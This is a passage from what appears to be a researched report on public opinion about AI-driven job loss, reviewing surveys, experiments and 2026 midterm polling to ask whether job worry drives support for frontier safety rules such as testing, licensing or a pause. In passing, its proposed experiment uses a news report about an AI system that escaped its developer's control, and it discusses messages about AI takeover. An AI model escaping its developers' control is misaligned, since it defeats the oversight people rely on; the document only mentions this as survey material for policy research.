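| Technology will improve some jobs | 0.23 | 0.14 (may be chance) | −0.04 (may be chance) | 0.28 |

(The article's text gives the basic income figure as 0.23 instead of 0.31.)

People who expected technology to replace jobs were more supportive of compensation, adaptation and a tax. Expecting technology to replace jobs and expecting it to improve them predicted support for training equally well, but only the expectation of job losses was associated with support for the tax. This fits the North American result, in which almost everyone likes retraining, but people who think technology replaces workers are more likely to want to tax or slow it.

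The two studies had different results on whether pessimists support training more than other people do, probably because their questions had different formats. Australian respondents could support both training and the tax, while American and Canadian respondents could not choose every policy. Politicians more often have to choose between policies, because time and money are limited.

The Australian results also have weaknesses. They measure whether people expect some jobs to go, not whether they worry about it. The analysis also doesn't control for party or ideology, so people on the left may have been more likely both to expect job losses and to want a tax. Churchill and colleagues warn that already favoring redistribution may lead people to see technology as more of a threat.

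### Job policies in recent polls

Working Families Power, an advocacy group that works with the progressive Working Families Party, commissioned a 2026 poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters. The poll defined the working class by income, education, type of work, home ownership and savings. The New Republic reports that 73% were concerned about AI causing job losses in the country, and 62% were concerned about effects on their own job, their household's income or the jobs of people close to them.

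These voters supported nearly every remedy. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that 84% supported free training or education for displaced workers, and 79% supported making companies share AI's productivity gains through better pay, stronger benefits or shorter hours. A tax on large companies that replace workers, which would pay for an unemployment fund, was supported by 69%.

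Fewer of these voters, 60%, supported a pause on building data centers to study their effects, so at least 24% backed free training but not this pause. Support for a data-center pause is a poor measure of support for a pause on frontier models, because the voters were also worried about their electricity bills. But if fear for jobs made people want to stop AI by any means, the gap in support between free training and the data-center pause would probably have been smaller.

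The sponsor wants candidates to campaign on these issues, and some of the wording favored that goal. For example, 73% agreed with a statement that contrasted AI that works for working people with AI that only makes billionaires richer. The sponsor's goal is less able to explain the order of the results, since the group had no obvious reason to make training look better than a tax on large companies.

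Britons were less enthusiastic about policies when each was presented with an alternative. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026 and gave them pairs of opposing statements.

| First statement | Opposing statement | Chose first | Chose opposing | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI companies closely to minimize unintended harm, even if this slows development and innovation | Let them develop AI as fast as possible, even at the risk of unintended harm | 66% | 13% | 21% |
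| Protect jobs and working conditions, even if AI adoption is slower and growth weaker | Encourage businesses to adopt AI, even if some jobs are lost or changed | 53% | 22% | 25% |
| The government should guarantee retraining and support for displaced workers | Individuals should mainly keep their own skills up to date | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| Companies that replace workers with AI should pay a tax for retraining | Companies should be free to adopt AI without extra taxes | 53% | 21% | 26% |

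(The report's headline on protecting jobs says 55%, but its chart shows 53%.)

Close regulation of AI companies was more popular than any of the three job policies. At least 13% of the public must have wanted close regulation without putting protecting jobs first, so jobs weren't their deciding reason. But "unintended harm" can include unemployment, and some of the other 53% may have chosen regulation to protect jobs.

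The same survey included 506 employers, of whom 37% expected widespread unemployment, compared with 57% of the public. Employers' support for close regulation was no lower than the public's, at 66%, but fewer employers were undecided (5%). Among people who chose a side, employers were 14 points less likely than the public to want close regulation, and between 12 and 20 points less likely to want each of the job policies. The gap was about as large for regulating AI companies as for protecting workers, which is what one would expect if the public's fear for jobs contributed to support for both. However, employers also have a commercial reason to oppose all four policies.

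Some workers want the government to protect jobs from AI even though they aren't worried about their own. In the Heldrich Center's *U.S. Workers Assess the Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs* (2024), 82% of American workers said it was important for the federal government to ensure that AI doesn't cost workers their jobs, but only 30% were concerned about losing their own. This means at least about half of all workers wanted this protection without being concerned about losing their own jobs.

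Americans prefer job creation to income support when they have to choose. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) describes a survey of 6,594 people in which 54% wanted the government to prioritize creating good jobs for people displaced by AI, 17% preferred direct income support, and 15% wanted neither. Offering only a basic income would therefore leave many of them unsatisfied.

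### The missing option

None of these surveys offered a choice between job policies and mandatory testing, licensing or a pause on frontier models.

| Survey | How people chose | Closest option to a frontier safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Borwein and colleagues | Up to three of ten policies | Regulating AI |
| Churchill and colleagues | Agreed or disagreed with each | None |
| Working Families Power, in The New Republic | Supported or opposed each | A pause on building data centers |
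| King's College London | One of two statements, four times | Close regulation of AI companies |
| Blue Rose Research | Job creation, income support or neither | None |

It is unknown how many people worried about jobs would give up a job policy to get a frontier safety rule. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but they could say so without giving anything up. A person might support a testing law in one poll and free training in another, yet always choose training when she had to pick one.

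It is also unknown whether people think frontier safety rules would protect jobs. Someone who believes, probably wrongly, that a licensing office would keep job-destroying models off the market has a reason to support licensing. That support might disappear once the office licensed such a model.

Magistro and two colleagues could fill part of this gap with the four YouGov surveys they plan to run over 18 months, each with 2,000 people, as described in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. If they added a testing rule and a pause to the old list of ten policies, the surveys would show whether Substituters want these two policies more than other people do, and which other policies Substituters would give up for them.

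### Whether job policies could draw support away from frontier rules

Some of this evidence suggests that people worried about jobs and people worried about catastrophe could campaign together for a pause, even if their reasons differ, because both would like AI to arrive more slowly. Substituters leaned towards taxing and regulating AI. More than half of Britons would accept weaker growth to protect jobs, and most low-wage American workers in the HarrisX survey would stop the development of AI that could eliminate many jobs.

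But slowing the use of AI is different from slowing its development, and people worried about jobs mainly need slower use. The directors of the two King's College London institutes behind the British survey disagree about what its respondents want. In the university's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), Elena Simperl says the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI", but to do it better. Bobby Duffy says the public's instinct is to "move more carefully", with regulation and job protection ahead of fast adoption. The results fit Duffy's view better, since majorities chose two statements that explicitly accepted slower development or slower adoption. Neither statement mentioned a halt, though, and according to The New Republic, the working-class Americans in the other poll didn't want to halt AI innovation.

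The opposing argument is that labor policies could satisfy people worried about jobs and leave frontier safety rules without their support. More than two dozen Democratic candidates and representatives already back one such policy, a plan to place Americans in union jobs, according to Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026). A voter who trusts this plan no longer needs a pause in AI development to protect her livelihood.

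Borwein and colleagues recommend something similar for a different reason. They want governments to build up workers' skills before opposition to AI hardens, to avoid a protectionist backlash like the one against free trade. If this worked, it would weaken the public's desire to delay AI, including any part of it that now adds to support for a pause. Blue Rose Research goes further and argues that talk of AI regulation doesn't address what voters want to know, which is who is looking out for them. But its report has no question comparing regulation with economic help, so this is the firm's interpretation rather than a finding.

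Retraining alone may not satisfy people, because Substituters were less inclined to choose it. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, which compares 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents, finds that the politicians favored long-term responses, while the public preferred protection from short-term harm. If governments keep offering retraining to people who want their current jobs protected, the demand to slow AI could persist.

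Fear for jobs could also turn into support for reducing immigration, which has little to do with AI. Substituters supported this more than Complementers did, and in the United States they were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020. Borwein and colleagues think Republican politicians, whose party has since allied itself with the big AI companies, could direct these voters' anxiety towards immigrants instead of the technology. That would neither help the worried workers nor build support for frontier safety rules.

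Mandatory testing has enough support from people who don't fear for jobs to survive if that fear fades, whereas a movement for a pause might depend on the fear continuing. Suppose that 70% of the public worries about jobs, that 74% of the worried and 64% of everyone else back mandatory testing, and that job worry causes the whole difference. Total support is then 71%, and it would fall to 64% if a generous jobs program ended the worry completely. Now suppose that 36% of the worried and 16% of everyone else want to stop the development of powerful AI. Total support is then 30%, and the same jobs program would cut it to 16%. The gaps between the worried and everyone else are invented, but the totals are close to those in real polls.

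## Experiments that raise the fear of job loss

A jobs program would reduce support for frontier safety rules only if some people support the rules because they worry about jobs. Comparing worried people with unworried people can't show whether they do. In an experiment, respondents are randomly assigned to read about job losses or not. With enough respondents, both groups contain about the same share of Democrats, of people who dislike AI and of people who agree with every survey statement. If the readers then want more regulation, by more than chance would produce, something they read must have caused the difference.

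Comparing the views of worried and unworried people can greatly exaggerate the effect of the worry. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 American workers and job seekers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots and AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. In the control group, which received no further information, people who saw no risk wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while people who were certain of losing their jobs wanted a rate of about a third. But fear may not be the reason for the difference, because a worker who adapts slowly may both fear automation and want a generous welfare state.

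To isolate the effect of fear, Golin and Rauh told other respondents, chosen at random, how workers in their occupation had rated their own risk of job loss in an earlier survey. When this number was at least 50 points above a respondent's own estimate, it raised the tax rate they wanted by 4 points. In the control group, respondents whose fear was 50 points higher wanted a tax rate roughly 9 points higher, so the measured effect was less than half the size of that difference. The true effect of fear could be somewhat larger, because people may not have fully believed the number.

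Researchers who randomly assign people to read a text can measure the effect of the text, which may not be the effect of worry about job loss. Besides worrying readers, a story about layoffs can make them angry at technology companies or give them the idea that the government could step in. A good experiment therefore raises worry about job loss and little else, and checks that the worry rose.

### A speech about AI and jobs

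Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested the kind of speech that a politician might give about the country's jobs. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. A control group of 3,304 people read no speech. Everyone else read one of three short speeches by an invented politician:

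- In the pessimistic speech, automation and AI destroy occupations, lower wages and enrich "tech tycoons". The politician promises to protect workers.
- In the optimistic speech, productivity rises, new jobs appear and machines take over the routine tasks. The politician promises to promote the technology.
- In the balanced speech, the effects are uncertain, and the politician promises both to promote the technology and to protect workers.

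Readers had to answer questions about the speech they were given correctly before they could continue. All respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave two arguments in their own words, which a language model sorted by theme. The table shows how each speech changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with the control group. The last two rows cover petitions that respondents could support later in the survey.

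| Answer | Pessimistic speech | Balanced speech | Optimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | +6.7 | +4.0 | −2.6 |
| Mentioned job losses as an argument | +12.1 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Would sign one of the petitions | +0.8 (may be chance) | −3.5 | −3.0 |
| Would sign the petition to protect workers | +0.9 (may be chance) | −1.4 (may be chance) | −2.3 |

The pessimistic speech raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene from 64% in the control group to about 71%. The effect was 10.8 percentage points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where it may be due to chance.

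This is good evidence that talk about job losses can make people want the government to act on AI, but weaker evidence that worry is the reason. The politician also attacked tycoons and promised protection, and some readers may have responded to that. Battiston and colleagues asked readers what AI would do to the country's jobs before the speech but not after it, so they couldn't check whether readers became more pessimistic. More readers did mention job losses, but people can repeat an argument they have just read without being more worried.

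Respondents could also select any number of nine policies, which covered taxes on robots, limits on big technology companies, income support, education and subsidies for innovation. The stronger demand for intervention didn't lead to a clear demand for any of them. Income support, education and limits on technology companies each became slightly more popular after every speech, even the optimistic one. Among the 10,877 respondents who passed an attention check, support for limits on technology companies rose by 2.5 points after the pessimistic speech and 2.4 after the optimistic one. Job worry can't explain this rise, because it was just as large among people who had read that AI would create jobs.

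The questions about the speeches may explain it. Readers had to answer them correctly, and some gave up at that point, especially younger, poorer and less educated people. The control group had no such questions. The readers who stayed may have been more patient respondents who ticked more policies. Battiston and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for age, education and income, but that wouldn't correct for differences in patience.

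The same problem could inflate the 6.7 points. But readers of the pessimistic and optimistic speeches were asked the same kind of questions, and they differed by 9.3 points on whether politicians should intervene. They also differed on the robot tax, which was about 4 points more popular after the pessimistic speech among people who passed the attention check. This matches the survey evidence that people who think technology replaces workers are more inclined to tax it.

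### Petitions and the follow-up survey

To measure something closer to political action, Battiston and colleagues also posted three petitions on Change.org, with much the same content as the speeches, and asked respondents whether they would sign one. About 43% said they would. At the end of the survey, these respondents received a link to the petition they had chosen, and 320 signed. They made up about 3% of the whole sample, or roughly one in 15 of those who had said they would sign.

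Some of this drop is due to the procedure. The polling company didn't allow the researchers to show the link right after the question, and signing on Change.org is public, unlike answering an anonymous survey. But political action usually takes some effort and is often public, so the 3% is probably a better guide than the 43% to how many people would act.

Among those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the petition to protect workers from AI and automation, and 12% the petition to promote the technology. About two thirds of all respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only about 1% signed the petition to protect workers.

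The pessimistic speech made people want intervention but had no clear effect on whether they said they would sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces people's willingness to act, but their results show this only for the balanced and optimistic speeches. They couldn't match signatures on the website to the speeches, so the effect on actual signing is unknown.

Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again. The four groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or in their support for any policy. If these respondents were split evenly among the groups, the margin of error on the difference between two groups was about 5 points. The researchers would probably have noticed an effect that was still 6.7 points, but could easily have missed one half that size.

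The experiment also exposed people to only one short speech. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the US presidential election and the German government collapsed, and either event could have made people forget a few paragraphs about AI. Hearing about AI layoffs every week for a year might change people's views for longer, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Fear for one's own job or for the country's

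Battiston and colleagues think sociotropic worry explains their results, because none of the speeches changed people's estimates of their own chance of losing a job to technology. The results for people over 65 further support this explanation. Few of them have a job to lose, yet the pessimistic speech made them 7.7 points more willing to sign the petition to protect workers. Comparing many subgroups will produce some large differences by chance, but this one is about four times its standard error. Manual workers became 5.2 points less willing to sign the petition, which may be due to chance.

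Golin and Rauh's experiment points to personal worry instead. People who learned that their risk was at least 50 points higher than they had thought wanted higher taxes and a basic income more than twice as large. Workers who received bad news also became more likely to say they would join a union and more supportive of government retraining programs, though no more likely to plan to retrain. By contrast, in a 2022 experiment by Ladreit, which Golin and Rauh summarize, learning about automation's effects on the whole economy changed people's beliefs about the economy but not about their own occupations, and their policy preferences didn't change.

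The bad news in Golin and Rauh's experiment also made people less likely to want to vote in the next presidential election. If this result is typical, worrying about their own jobs could make people want more government help but also make them less politically active.

Massimo Anelli and three other researchers ran an experiment in three countries that showed workers what AI can do in their jobs. According to *What if you see it?*, a seminar announcement from the Italian research institute FBK-IRVAPP, they informed workers in 176 occupations about the ability of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to do the most frequent tasks in their field. Battiston and colleagues report that workers watched a video of a model doing their own most frequent core task. The videos changed support for an automation tax and AI regulation, presumably by raising it, but did not change support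 for traditional redistribution.

This result is more relevant to frontier safety rules than Golin and Rauh's because it concerns limits on the technology, but it doesn't show that fear was the reason. The researchers wanted to learn which workers see these models as a threat and which as an opportunity, so the same kind of video may have frightened some people and encouraged others.

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested whether worry about society as a whole and worry about one's own job affect support for regulating AI. Some respondents read about technology's effects on routine, repetitive work, others read about its effects on white-collar work, and a placebo group read neither. If worry about society matters, either text should raise support for regulation. If personal worry matters too, the text about a person's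 own kind of job should raise it more. On average, the texts had only modest effects. But people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the texts about AI, in the way Heinrich and Witko had predicted.

People may need to know something about AI before self-interest affects their views. An accountant, for example, has to understand that software can do accounts before news about it feels threatening. However, Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between people who knew little about AI and everyone else. Their speeches were about the whole economy, and a listener needs no technical knowledge to understand the claim that jobs will disappear.

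Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, used a 2019 conjoint experiment to compare a personal loss with a benefit to society. Each of the 932 participants, from five countries, saw five pairs of invented algorithms and chose which one in each pair the government should prohibit. One feature was the risk of unemployment for the respondent and similar people, and another was whether the algorithm created jobs in society. The table shows, in percentage points, how four of the possible features changed the probability that people would choose to prohibit an algorithm.

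| Country | High risk of unemployment | Creates new jobs | Collects data without consent | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
| United Kingdom | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | −3 (may be chance) | +9 |
| China | +7 | −13 | +9 (may be chance) | +4 (may be chance) |
| India | +7 (for a somewhat high risk) | −7 (may be chance) | +8 | +2 (may be chance) |

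People cared about both their own jobs and other people's. In Germany and Britain, the promise of new jobs elsewhere roughly canceled out the threat to a person's own job. If one adds the two effects, Germans were 2 points more likely to prohibit an algorithm that endangered their own jobs but created jobs elsewhere, and Britons were 3 points less likely.

Job loss was also only one of several reasons to prohibit an algorithm, and in Germany and the United Kingdom it mattered less than collecting data without consent. Since respondents had to prohibit one algorithm in every pair, the experiment shows which kinds they would rather prohibit, but not whether they wanted to prohibit any. The samples were small, averaging fewer than 200 people per country.

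A British experiment varied people's experience of AI rather than their information about it. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia surveyed 1,041 working-age adults with ChatGPT accounts for *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024). They encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT for three work tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute, and told the rest to do the tasks without it.

The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs, more negative about AI and more supportive of progressive social policy. Only the last prediction was correct. The ChatGPT users were no more afraid for their jobs than the others, and they were less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity or to support government limits on its use.

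Haslberger and colleagues suggest that the users expected to benefit but worried about people who wouldn't. This sociotropic explanation is plausible, but they hadn't preregistered it, and support for social policy could have risen for other reasons. More importantly for frontier safety rules, support for helping workers rose while support for limiting AI fell, so any added concern for other people's jobs didn't produce a demand to restrict the technology.

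Hartley and colleagues found more fear of job loss among people who use AI at work. In the experiment, half an hour with ChatGPT didn't cause such fear, so the difference may have more to do with people's jobs, or with what they see over months of use. Newer models can also do much more of a person's job than ChatGPT could in 2023.

### Where the experiments disagree

The simplest way to reconcile these results is that a threat to the country's jobs makes people want politicians to act, while a threat to their own jobs changes which policies they want. A series of studies by Baobao Zhang, described by Haslberger and colleagues, does not fit this explanation. In those studies, information about automation changed people's beliefs but not their policy preferences, even when the information was about their own jobs.

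Zhang and Anil Menon also tried to make the threat feel closer. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI that could replace workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. The forecasts hardly changed support for retraining, a basic income and limits on automation.

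The texts hardly raised worry either, and only the 2060 date had a statistically significant effect on it, perhaps because people found that date more believable. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether worry affects support for regulation. It is better evidence that a forecast alone doesn't frighten people much, and that people may not believe campaigners who warn of imminent job losses.

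The experiments also differ on which policies gain support when people worry about their own jobs. Golin and Rauh found more support for taxes and income support. Anelli and his colleagues found more support for limits on technology but not for redistribution, as did Gallego and colleagues in a 2022 experiment that Haslberger and colleagues summarize. The difference may come from what participants saw. A worker who reads a percentage may think about needing money, while one who watches a video of a model doing her work may think about stopping the technology. If so, seeing AI at work would raise support for a pause more than reading unemployment forecasts would.

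Reassurance doesn't simply reverse these effects. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about automation's likely effects on work. The information reduced their concern but moved their policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on their prior beliefs. A government that calmed fears about work therefore couldn't count on weaker demand for action from everyone.

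### From "AI regulation" to frontier safety rules

The outcomes in these experiments mostly differ greatly from frontier safety rules, and none of the following rules would require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Battiston and colleagues' regulation option covered AI and social media, with the stated aims of protecting privacy, preventing mass data collection and face recognition, and giving people control over their data. Ehret's respondents prohibited the use of a particular algorithm. Menon and Zhang asked about limits on automation.

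If job worry makes people more hostile to AI in general, its effect on support for one kind of regulation might carry over to another. The British experiment gives some reason to expect this, because people who used ChatGPT became less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity and less likely to support limits on it. But their job worry didn't change, so the experiment shows only that seeing AI as a threat and supporting limits on it can move together. The carryover would be smaller if people specifically want to protect jobs, because that would give them no reason to support safety tests as well.

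Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, doubt that such experiments predict real political behavior, arguing that asking people to imagine losing their jobs to AI strongly shapes their answers. The criticism applies most to experiments with vivid texts, and the gap between 43% and 3% in the petition study supports it. It applies less to comparisons between speeches, because all the readers were thinking about AI and jobs.

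The experiments are also getting old. Battiston and colleagues finished their main survey in November 2024, and the other surveys with known dates came earlier. Americans have since become more pessimistic about jobs, so new experiments could show smaller effects because fewer people are left to persuade. The pessimistic speech that Battiston and colleagues used mainly led people who had been optimistic to mention job losses. But effects could also be larger now, because more people know what AI can do, and knowledgeable people responded most in Heinrich and Witko's study.

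New fieldwork may not fill the gap. *Perceptions on AI in the Italian labor market* (2025) is the registration of an experiment planned for September 2025 to May 2026. The experiment is designed to test different ways of presenting AI's effects on work, including the replacement of workers. The listed outcome is support for welfare policies.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers raised job worry and then measured support for mandatory testing, licensing and a pause. An experiment that did so could assign people at random to one of four groups:

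- The first group reads a news report about AI replacing workers across the country.
- The second watches a model do the main task of their own occupation.
- The third reads about an AI system that escaped its developer's control, with no mention of jobs.
- The fourth reads a report of similar length about something unrelated to AI.

The material should not mention any policy or politician, so that people who want a rule afterwards have reached that view themselves. The researchers would then ask only a random half of each group how much they worry about their own jobs, jobs nationally and catastrophic risk, because these questions could affect the answers about policy.

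Researchers would need to describe each rule concretely and include a serious objection to it. They should also tell a random half of the respondents that the testing and licensing rules aren't meant to protect jobs. If support rises only among the other half, those respondents probably back the rules because they mistakenly believe the rules would protect their jobs.

| If job worry matters because people… | Effect of the material about jobs | Effect of the report about lost control |
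|---|---|---|
| want to keep their jobs or other people's | More support for a pause, little change for testing and licensing | More support for all three rules, without more job worry |
| think the rules protect jobs | More support for all three, but not for testing and licensing once they know the rules' purpose | More support for all three, without more job worry |
| become more uneasy about AI in general | More support for all three | More support for all three, and more job worry too |

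The report about lost control is essential for separating job worry from general unease. Respondents should also have to choose between the safety rules and job policies such as retraining.

Support for testing is already very high, so researchers could leave more room for change by asking how strongly people support each rule or how strict it should be.

The experiment would have to be large, because the effect on a specific rule would probably be smaller than the 6.7-point effect Battiston and colleagues found on a very general question. Researchers would need about 4,400 people in each of the four groups, or 17,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect on a rule that half the public supports, at the usual 5% significance level.

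Measuring whether the effect lasts would be harder still. Battiston and colleagues' follow-up covered about a quarter of their original sample. At that rate, a study of 17,600 people would retain 4,400, or 1,100 per group, enough to detect a lasting effect of about 6 points but not one of 3.

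## Whether agreement lasts into priorities, action and votes

Even if an experiment permanently raised support for a frontier safety rule, politicians might have no reason to pass it. Their incentive depends on salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with others. A voter who favors mandatory testing but chooses between candidates based on grocery prices gives neither candidate a reason to promise testing.

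### Why popular rules can lose

Suppose 800 of a district's 1,000 voters support a testing law and 200 oppose it. Of the supporters, 1% would change their vote over the law, compared with 10% of the opponents, some of whom work in the industry. A representative who backs the law would gain 8 votes and lose 20, even though her voters favor it by four to one. To break even, she would need 2.5% of the supporters to change their vote over it.

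In January and February 2026, 81% of voters in ten toss-up House districts preferred guardrails on AI to no regulation, as did 81% in eight states with competitive Senate races, according to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026). These figures show that guardrails were popular, but not whether promising them would win a candidate any votes.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues the public gives low priority, and that the technology lobby will then tend to get its way. In Seismic's June 2025 survey, people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. The industry also has money to spend. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and an OpenAI co-founder, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced backing. Its affiliates have supported candidates from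 both parties (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, when few Americans considered AI a priority, so low salience doesn't rule out new laws. But SB 53 lets developers set their own risk thresholds, and companies can influence such details more easily when few voters are paying attention. A pause in AI development would cost companies far more than SB 53 does, so it would probably need much stronger public pressure.

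### AI's rank among voters' concerns

AI is a much higher priority for Americans than it was in late 2025, though still far from the top. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, according to its report *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but well behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

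Job worry alone is unlikely to explain this rise. In Gallup's polls, about three quarters of Americans had for years expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, yet hardly anyone called AI a priority at the end of 2025. The rise after August followed alarming safety news: the Hugging Face hack in July and a September call from the head of Anthropic for the leading companies to slow down together (Landymore 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Local fights over data centers were going on at the same time, so safety news may not explain the whole rise.

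Some worry about losing jobs to AI may also be counted under other answers. A voter who fears that AI will take her job can choose "jobs and the economy" instead of AI. Politicians who wanted her vote would then talk about employment rather than about testing models for dangerous capabilities.

How important AI appears to voters also depends heavily on the question. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from October 8 to 12, about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). That was about the same as the share who wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration, and half the share who wanted it to lower the cost of living. The table includes another result from this poll and one from Gallup, both reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead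 Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

| What people were choosing | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What drove their vote | AI: 1% | Cygnal, in Mills |
| Five issues for the president and Congress | AI: 21% | Navigator Research |
| Issues extremely important to their vote for Congress | Data-center construction: 30% | Gallup, in EconoTimes |
| The most important issues in their vote | AI: 35% | AP-NORC, in EconoTimes |
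| High priorities for the next Congress | New AI laws: about 40% | AP-NORC, in Sanders and Catalini |

More people name AI as important to their vote when they can choose several issues. In the AP-NORC poll, which let respondents choose many, 35% included AI and 85% included the economy. The 35% would not necessarily choose a candidate because of AI. Even so, that share is far below the 91% in Quinnipiac's September poll who considered AI guardrails important.

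The other pre-election polls found similar priorities. The economy, healthcare and the war in Iran led voters' priorities in Gallup's October survey (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Pew found that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

### The November 2026 midterms

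The midterm elections showed that people will vote against data centers when the question is on the ballot, but gave little sign that AI determined their choice of candidate.

In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters on election day named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. In a separate survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, Mills reports.

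In local ballot measures, by contrast, opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. These votes are real political action, but they took place only where data centers were already contentious enough to reach the ballot, so the results can't represent the whole country.

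It is also unclear how much the votes had to do with jobs or catastrophe. Voters raised concerns about electricity bills, water and the environment. In focus groups, Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, heard people describe data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". That complaint is about how few jobs the buildings create, not how many AI might destroy. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings. If so, a data center may give people a way to vote against AI that they otherwise lack, since they can vote directly on a frontier safety rule only if somebody puts one on a ballot.

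Exit polls suggest a bigger role for data centers than Cygnal's 1% does. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called them a major factor, though voters could presumably say that of several issues. Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed having one built nearby, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so party mattered more to them than data centers did.

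Candidates who want to campaign on job loss may also lack solutions to offer. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, met young union members who feared for the careers they were just starting. Asked what politicians could offer them, he told *Newsweek* that he didn't think there was a robust set of answers yet. He mentioned training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but said it would be hard to prove that AI had caused a layoff.

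In a 2024 study by Borwein and colleagues, promises to protect workers helped candidates less when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring (moving jobs to other countries). Voters may find it easier to blame another country than a technology they use themselves. Politicians may therefore have had less to gain from public worry about AI taking jobs than you would expect from how common that worry is.

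The difference may have shrunk since then. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended in early October 2026, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers and 60% for illegal immigration, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). It would take a new experiment to test whether candidates now gain more by promising protection from AI.

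### Seismic's message test

Some campaigners hope that talking about jobs will make AI matter more to the public. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this idea on October 20 and 21, 2025, with 1,063 Americans from online panels. They wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk (the danger of human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

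The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Over 15 questions, a respondent saw each message about three times on average. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

The simplest way to turn these choices into a score is to count them:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

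Suppose people saw a message 3,500 times and chose it as the most compelling 1,200 times and the least compelling 500 times. Its score would be (1,200 − 500) / 3,500, or 0.2. If everyone chose at random, each message would be chosen as the most compelling a quarter of the time and the least compelling just as often, so its score would be about zero.

This method has a clear advantage over asking people to rate each message, because nobody can call every message very compelling, and the habit of agreeing with survey statements can't inflate the results. But every question produces exactly one winner and one loser, so the scores only compare messages with one another. One theme would have come first and another last whether all 18 messages had made people eager to write to Congress or none had.

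Jobs had the highest average score, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people more often chose inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six.

Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about jobs came first because inflation and living costs made the threat of job loss feel immediate. They give three reasons why talk of extinction fails: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. All three are plausible, but the message test measured none of them. The first also doesn't easily explain why messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk,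 since both were about mass death. The researchers attribute that result partly to global security worries at the time.

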